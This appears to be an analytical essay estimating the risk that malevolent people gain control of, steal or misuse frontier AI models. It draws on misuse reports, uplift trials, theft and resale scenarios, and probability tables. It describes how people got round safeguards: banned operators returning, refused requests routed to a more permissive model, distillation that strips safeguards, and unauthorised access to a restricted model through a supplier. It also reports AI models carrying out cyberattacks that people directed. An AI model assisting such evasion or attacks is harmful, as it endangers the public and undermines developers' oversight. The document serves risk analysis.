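Banned users often come back. After Anthropic closed the accounts of a platform that sold AI access to virologists, the operator was using Anthropic's models again within days. The platform also used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. No developer can count the people who run an open-weight model on their own machines.

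Misuse reports, like the counts of past attackers, leave out people who are waiting for better means, because these people have no reason to reveal their plans to a model that can't help them.

### How fast does capability reach the public?

Open-weight models seem to be only months behind the frontier, so unrestricted use of them matters much more than it would if they were ten years behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

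These figures compare models that have already been released. If a company uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight equivalent appears four months after the release, the company has had a seven-month lead. Test scores may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models if their developers trained them with the tests in mind.

Distillation may help keep the gap short. Anthropic says operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba collected more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. It also says Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a distilled model, and that such a model can gain dangerous biological or cyber skills even if few of the exchanges concern those subjects. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from distilling its models, but the technical claim is plausible because general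 reasoning is useful for almost any task.

For someone who wants to cause a pandemic or disable a hospital network, a delay of four to seven months is a minor obstacle. Once a sufficiently capable model is public, anyone who can pay for the hardware can almost certainly get access, and only a lack of willingness or practical skill limits the number of attempts. Safeguards on closed models still help if defenders use the delay to repair software or prepare vaccines.

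The same few months could matter much more for a takeover. If AI progress is gradual, a leader four months ahead would probably have to share power with nearly equal competitors, but in a hard takeoff, four months might be enough to make the lead permanent.

The gap could also change, since it depends on some companies choosing to publish strong models. They might stop, or governments might forbid them to publish an AGI. But a published model can't be recalled, so any restriction has to come before a dangerous model is released.

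### Restricted release

Developers of closed models increasingly withhold their strongest models, or those models' most dangerous abilities, from the general public. Anthropic has done this with its Mythos models, which have advanced cyber skills. It says it wants to give defenders the most powerful tools first. In 2026 it extended Project Glasswing, the programme through which it shares the Mythos models, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. The public gets Fable, which has stronger safeguards than Anthropic's older models.

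So far the approach seems to help. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos in the period its September report covers. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, tried to extract Fable's cyber skills but gave up and turned to models that it thought had weaker safeguards. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu could get help from only two of Anthropic's weakest models, because Anthropic's classifiers blocked the work on its other models. But Fable and Mythos are new, and few people can use Mythos, so we would expect few cases of misuse even without good safeguards.

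A restricted model still has many users. If each of the 150 new organisations let 20 people use it (an invented number), that would add 3,000 people, more than half of Anthropic's own workforce. Anthropic wouldn't have chosen or vetted them individually, though they would have no access to the weights.

Limiting a model to trusted organisations does not appear to keep everyone else out. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a few members of a private online forum were using Mythos Preview, an early version, without permission, after gaining access through one of Anthropic's outside suppliers. They were reportedly curious about unreleased models and meant no harm, and Anthropic said it was investigating. The group could use the model but did not control it, and Anthropic could presumably shut them out.

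Governments can also restrict access. Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had stopped access to a model after the Trump administration declared the company's most advanced models a security risk and barred everyone outside the United States from using them. A rule like this may hinder foreign spies, but it does nothing about an American who wants to kill people, and two of the four attacks described above took place in the United States.

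### How much does access help a novice?

Access is dangerous only if it lets people do things they otherwise couldn't. Researchers call this added ability "uplift", and the best laboratory test of it was a trial that the research organisation Active Site published in February 2026. Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted harmless tasks that together resemble the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

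Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core steps, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial can't rule out that AI nearly doubled the success rate or that it reduced it. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers' analysis suggested a modest benefit, with success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range of uncertainty included no benefit.

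AI helped much more when the work did not require a laboratory. In a study published in February 2026 by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, novices answered difficult biology questions about four times as accurately with AI models as with the internet alone. On some tests, novices with AI beat experts without it. The difference between laboratory and other work is consistent with the history of Aum Shinrikyo, whose biological weapons failed partly because its members lacked practical skill.

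Both studies are already partly out of date. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and there seems to be no comparable trial of 2026 models. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give the same assurance about its current models. This is a weaker claim than saying the current models would help a novice succeed, and Anthropic has to make cautious decisions before the evidence is complete. Even so, the weak results from 2025 are not a safe basis for estimates about AGI.

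Uplift appears to be larger in hacking, because the AI can do the work itself. Anthropic found that in most of the cyber operations in its September report, AI carried out or coordinated the attack while people chose the targets and reviewed what was stolen. Among the 832 banned accounts, the least skilled users averaged about 16 different techniques and the most skilled about 20. Before AI, one would have expected a much wider gap. These figures come from people already trying to break the law, with no control group, so they can't show how much AI improved anyone's chances of success.

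An AGI could extend this pattern to biology if it could direct laboratory robots or hire contractors who did not know what they were making. The need for laboratory skill would then be a weaker barrier than it was in the 2025 trial, and many more people would have a realistic chance of causing a catastrophe without controlling a frontier system.

### When a thief sells to someone worse

Someone could also get unrestricted use of a frontier model by stealing it. A small group of professional criminals would have trouble getting past good security, and most would be motivated by money. But in Buhler's example, a malevolent project buys the model from a criminal, so no single person needs both the skill to steal it and the wish to misuse it.

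Any estimate that multiplies the share of people who are malevolent by the share who could steal a model leaves out malevolent people who buy a stolen one. Suppose that for every malevolent person who steals a model, 20 other people steal one only for money. If half of those 20 find a buyer, and one buyer in ten is malevolent, resale gives a model to 20 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1 more malevolent person, which doubles the number who have one. These inputs are invented, but because greed is much more common than a wish for catastrophe, even a small chance that a buyer is malevolent can matter.

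A market for access already exists. The ShinyHunters hackers used a stolen key to a company's AI account for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic also found a reseller that served more than a dozen unrelated customers through one account, and one customer drafted a research proposal on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The reseller may not have known what its customers were doing or had any reason to ask.

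These sellers were offering use of a model, which the developer can cut off. Stolen weights would be worse, because a thief can sell them many times and each buyer can pass them on. But a buyer can't easily check that the files are genuine before paying, advertising them would attract the police and intelligence services, and running a frontier model takes expensive computers. These obstacles favour buyers with money and patience, such as states and rich individuals, over the desperate people who make up most of the known attackers. The obstacles would largely disappear if the thief or a later buyer posted the weights online.

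## How many people combine malevolent intent with a realistic route?

Three groups illustrate the calculation: 500 core staff at frontier AI projects, 3,000 very wealthy outsiders and 100,000 skilled criminals. Suppose 4.5% of each group are malevolent, and 1% of those would try to gain control of an AGI in the years when the first such systems appear. Multiplying across each row gives the expected number of successes for that group.

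| Group | People | Share malevolent | Attempt rate | Access probability | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core staff | 500 (assumed) | 4.5% (inferred) | 1% (assumed) | 50% (assumed) | 0.11 |
| Very wealthy outsiders | 3,000 (measured) | 4.5% (inferred) | 1% (assumed) | 1% (assumed) | 0.014 |
| Skilled criminals | 100,000 (assumed) | 4.5% (inferred) | 1% (assumed) | 0.01% (assumed) | 0.0045 |

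Only the 3,000 comes from a direct count, the Forbes list of billionaires. The 4.5% is the meta-analysis's pooled rate of psychopathy, which may not hold for engineers, billionaires or hackers. The access probabilities are based on guesses by a commenter on *Malicious non-state actors and AI safety*, who gave 0.01% as their own chance of success if they tried their hardest. The other inputs are round numbers.

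The three groups together produce about 0.13 expected successes. If the same period happened 100 times, malevolent people would gain control about 13 times on average. Core staff account for 86% of the expected successes but make up less than half a per cent of the people.

About 158 people in the table have malevolent traits and at least a 1% chance of access (22.5 core staff and 135 wealthy outsiders). Fewer than two of them would try. The count of 158 is sensitive to the threshold, because the wealthy outsiders' chance of access is exactly 1%. If their chance were 0.9%, the count would fall to about 22, but the expected number of successes would hardly change.

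### Changing one input at a time

The next table changes one input in each row and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Core staff | Wealthy outsiders | Criminals | Total | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.014 | 0.0045 | 0.13 | 12% |
| 1.2% malevolent in every group | 0.030 | 0.0036 | 0.0012 | 0.035 | 3.4% |
| 19% malevolent among the 50 most senior staff | 0.15 | 0.014 | 0.0045 | 0.17 | 15% |
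| 0.1% attempt rate in every group | 0.011 | 0.0014 | 0.00045 | 0.013 | 1.3% |
| 10% attempt rate among the wealthy only | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.0045 | 0.25 | 22% |
| Criminals' access rises a hundredfold, to 1% | 0.11 | 0.014 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 44% |

Changing every group's result by the same proportion changes the total but not the ranking. For example, using the PCL-R rate of 1.2% instead of 4.5% cuts every result by almost three quarters, but core staff still come first.

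The 19% comes from a guess about who runs AI projects. A LessWrong commenter suggested that the odds of psychopathy and narcissism are roughly five times as high among future heads of AGI projects as in the general population. Odds are the number of people with a trait divided by the number without it, so multiplying them by five turns a rate of 4.5% into 19% and a rate of 1.2% into 5.7%. The commenter on the other side of the discussion was much more optimistic about human nature but guessed that 1% of humanity and 5% of people in control of AGI projects are more sadistic than empathetic, which is also about a fivefold difference. The two were replying to each other, so their agreement is little extra evidence for the figure.

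A factor of five is within the range suggested by Babiak's data on managers, though the broader evidence on leadership suggests a smaller one. The factor has a limited effect on this calculation because the 50 leaders are only a tenth of the core staff. It would matter much more if leaders also had a higher attempt rate, which is likely because an attempt takes them so little effort.

For the malevolent share alone to put the wealthy ahead of core staff, 37.5% of the wealthy would have to be malevolent, which is implausible. An attempt rate of 10%, which is believable for people who can found a company, would put them slightly ahead. The wealthy would also come out ahead if only 50 people had core-staff access, because those 50 would contribute 0.011.

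The largest change comes from a theft or release that gives criminals a hundred times more access. They then contribute nearly four fifths of the total, though a 25-fold increase would have been enough to match core staff's contribution. The number of malevolent people with at least a 1% chance rises from 158 to about 4,660. But after a public release, most of them would have unrestricted use rather than exclusive control.

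The illustration leaves out heads of government, who may matter as much as anyone in it. Suppose two leaders each have a 50% chance of controlling an AGI and ten others each have a 10% chance. If 4.5% of such leaders are malevolent, and all of them seek AGI because their governments would do so anyway, they add (2 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.1) × 0.045 = 0.09 expected successes. These twelve leaders would then contribute almost as much as the 500 core staff. These inputs are guesses too, but leaving the leaders out amounts to assuming they pose no danger.

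### Converting unequal actors into equal ones

John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, has studied what happens when many people can each end civilisation. His model, from *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019), needs only the number of such people, N, and the chance P that each of them does it in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that civilisation survives for t years is (1 − P)^(N × t). Setting this equal to one half gives the median lifetime:

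median lifetime = ln 0.5 / (N × ln(1 − P))

Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, imagines 3,000 molecular biologists who know how to collapse civilisation, each with a one-in-a-million chance of doing so per year. Civilisation's median lifetime would then be 231 years, or 23 years if there were 30,000 such biologists.

Some actors are more dangerous than others, and Sotos accounts for this by counting someone with three times the usual chance as three people. This works as long as nobody's chance is above about 10% per year. An actor with a 5% chance per year therefore counts as 50,000 people with a one-in-a-million chance each.

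In the illustration, multiplying each group's size by its probability of access gives 250 for core staff, 30 for the wealthy and 10 for criminals. The 103,500 people are therefore equivalent to 290 people who would be certain to succeed if they tried. The expected number of successes is 290 times the share of people who are both malevolent and willing to try, and it reaches 1 when that share is about 0.34%.

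In the illustration, this share is 4.5% × 1%, or 450 people per million. We can compare it with known or estimated rates of other serious acts.

| Rate used | People per million | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| The illustration | 450 | 0.13 |
| Known spies among Americans with security clearances, over a 30-year career | 30 | 0.0087 |
| Biologists who would try to make a virus for an attack, over ten years | 3 | 0.0009 |
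| Public mass shooters in the United States, over 50 years of adult life | 0.6 | 0.0002 |

The rate for biologists comes from *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), which estimates that about 0.3 in every million capable people with laboratory doctorates in biology would attempt an attack each year. This is a judgement informed by past cases, because there have been too few attacks to measure the rate directly.

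All three rates are far below 450 per million, so the 1% attempt rate looks much too high for people who want mass death. It may be reasonable for people who want power, because they have far more to gain from an AGI than from a virus or a stolen secret. The total therefore depends mostly on how many people with dark traits would try to gain power through AGI, which none of these rates measures.

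The result also depends on the period the attempt rate covers. If the 1% applies to a decade, the illustration gives about 0.013 expected successes per year, and the chance of at least one success would reach 50% after 53 years. If it applies to one year, the chance would reach 50% after just over five years. Both figures assume that the number of people and their chances stay the same, which is unrealistic when open-weight models are a few months behind the frontier.

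### Traits, access and shared defences

Multiplying averages assumes that the malevolent members of a group have the same average access as its other members. Suppose that 20 elite hackers each have a 50% chance of stealing an AGI and the other 99,980 criminals have no chance. The average is still 0.01%. If malevolence is as common among the 20 as among the other criminals, the group still contributes 0.0045 expected successes. If all 20 are malevolent, it contributes 20 × 1% × 50% = 0.1, about 22 times as much, and if none of them is, it contributes nothing.

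The estimate for core staff can't be too low by nearly as much. They already have a 50% chance of access on average, so their contribution would only double if every malevolent employee were certain to have it. Knowing something about the few hackers who are good enough to steal a frontier model would therefore be more useful than surveying personality traits among hackers in general.

Easier access may also increase the attempt rate. Righetti models a scenario in which AI makes it easier to produce viruses and the attempt rate doubles among people without a doctorate in laboratory biology. A calculation that raises the access probability but not the attempt rate may understate the effect of a leak.

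Attempts are not independent either, because many attackers face the same defences. Suppose 45 criminals each have a 1% chance of stealing a model. If their attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^45, or 36%. If they all rely on the same security flaw, which has a 1% chance of existing, then either all of them succeed or none does, and the chance of at least one success is 1%. The expected number of successes is 0.45 in both cases.

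A company that wants to prevent even one theft would much rather face a 1% chance than a 36% chance. But the 1% may be less reassuring to someone estimating the harm, because if the shared flaw existed, 45 people would get the model at once.

The number of obstacles affects how the groups rank. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) asked whether many weak actors or a few powerful ones pose the greater biological threat. They modelled an attack as a chain of steps that a more powerful actor is more likely to complete, in a world where a few actors have far more power than the rest. According to the abstract, the likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, even though weak ones are far more numerous. If an attack takes fewer steps, weak actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

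The same thing happens in the illustration. Suppose that gaining control of an AGI takes four steps, and that criminals have a 10% chance at each step while core staff have an 84% chance. Their chances of completing all four are then the 0.01% and 50% in the original table. With one step removed, core staff still have more expected successes than criminals (0.13 against 0.045). With two removed, criminals have more (0.45 against 0.16). A leak of the weights could remove two steps at once, so criminals could overtake core staff without any change in anyone's personality.

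### What point guesses hide

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord found a serious problem in a similar calculation. Astronomers estimate the number of alien civilisations by multiplying the number of stars by a series of probabilities, such as the chance that life appears on a suitable planet. The result often suggests that our galaxy should contain many civilisations, so it is puzzling that nobody has seen any.

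Sandberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with nine made-up probabilities, each of which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is 3.7 × 10^−44. But when they had a computer draw each number at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time. Several of the numbers often come out low together, which makes their product tiny, and multiplying the averages leaves out that possibility.

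We can apply the same method to the malevolent share and the attempt rate. The table gives the chance of at least one success for three measured rates of psychopathy and three attempt rates, keeping the original numbers of people and access probabilities.

| Share malevolent | 0.1% try | 1% try | 10% try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27% | 0.08% | 0.8% | 7.5% |
| 1.2% | 0.3% | 3.4% | 29% |
| 4.5% | 1.3% | 12% | 73% |

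If all nine combinations are equally likely, the average chance is 14%, close to the 12% from the single guess. But the results vary too widely for either figure to look precise. Four combinations give less than 2%, the middle one gives 3.4%, and the worst case accounts for more than half of the average. Ruling out a 10% attempt rate would reduce the average to about 3%. Including uncertainty about access and the number of people would widen the range further.

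Uncertainty can lower the chance of at least one success as well as raise it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that no malevolent person would try and a 10% chance that a tenth of them would. The average attempt rate is still 1%, and the expected number of successes is still 0.13. But the chance of at least one success falls from 12% to 7%, because successes occur only in the second case, where there may be several. Similarly, in the galaxy example, the expected number of civilisations is high because some possible galaxies are crowded, even though many others are empty.

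The expected number of successes and the chance of at least one also move further apart as the numbers grow. When the expected number is 1, there is still a 37% chance that nobody succeeds, and when it is 3, that chance is about 5%. The chance of at least one success matters more if a single success would be irreversible, as in a takeover, but the expected number is the better measure if each success does separate damage, as with cyberattacks.

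### Where one in eight goes wrong

keti's estimate in *Malicious non-state actors and AI safety* multiplied three probabilities of 0.5 and got 1/8. The multiplication itself is fine, because each condition takes the previous ones for granted. The trouble is that the 0.5s express ignorance, so the answer depends on how one divides up the problem. If acquiring the code meant breaking in and then getting away, each with a probability of 0.5, the same reasoning would give 1/16.

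Listing alternative routes has the opposite effect. Buhler describes six, and if each independently had a 0.5 probability of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.5^6, or 98%. Buhler also includes people whose malevolent aims would not by themselves cause a lasting catastrophe. keti's conditions do not cover the case where such a person tries to reverse a benevolent AGI's goals and gets something far worse than intended.

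keti asked what could justify much lower probabilities. For the existence of a malicious person, probably nothing does, since there are eight billion candidates. The probability of getting the code is where 0.5 needs defending, since it should depend on how many malicious people there are, how many would try, and what positions they hold. keti's wording also concerns whether someone *can* acquire the code, which is easier to satisfy than whether someone does.

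keti puts the probability of the first two conditions together at 25%, while the illustration gives a 12% chance of at least one success. Multiplying that 12% by keti's 0.5 for establishing a singleton gives 6%, about half of keti's 12.5%. The agreement between the two estimates is mostly luck, as the table of nine combinations shows. Both results apply only if there is a hard takeoff. If a hard takeoff had a 20% chance, keti's figure would fall to 2.5%.

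### Forecasts of AI-enabled attacks

Published forecasts mostly concern biological or cyber attacks rather than control of an AGI, but they were made much more carefully than the guesses on LessWrong. Righetti's model is very similar to the formula here. Its inputs are the number of people in each group, the share able to make a virus, the share who would try, and their chance of success. It covers only attacks by individuals or very small groups, and its central estimate is a 0.15% chance per year that such an attack causes an epidemic, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 1.4%.

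The estimate rises to 1.0% per year (0.15% to 13%) if AI helps with planning and lets an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and nobody adds further safeguards. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed the model. Their median estimates were slightly lower, at 0.1% and 0.6%.

In this scenario, the number of people who could make a virus grows about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk grows only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try. A leaked AGI might have a similar effect, adding many people with access but fewer who would misuse it.

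A larger survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, produced slightly higher numbers. It covered 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several specified abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The question was about 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Human-caused epidemics include those started by laboratory accidents, which may explain part of the difference from Righetti's estimate.

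Forecasters were later able to compare their predictions with the results of Active Site's laboratory trial, which found little benefit from mid-2025 models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than the experts, and that most forecasters then slightly lowered their estimates for 2028. They also expected that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double, presumably because they thought laboratory skill was just one of several obstacles.

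*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure from a survey of 272 AI experts in late 2025. Those who rated AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks gave an average probability of 21% that these would cause a catastrophe by 2030, or 12% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. A 21% risk spread evenly over five years is about 4.6% per year, 15 times the baseline risk in the biosecurity survey.

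Much of the gap comes from the definition. An event counted as a catastrophe if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a severe cyberattack could cause such losses without killing anyone. The category also includes weapons used by states. The experts rated only risks in their own field, which people may enter because they already think the danger is large. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths, produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.
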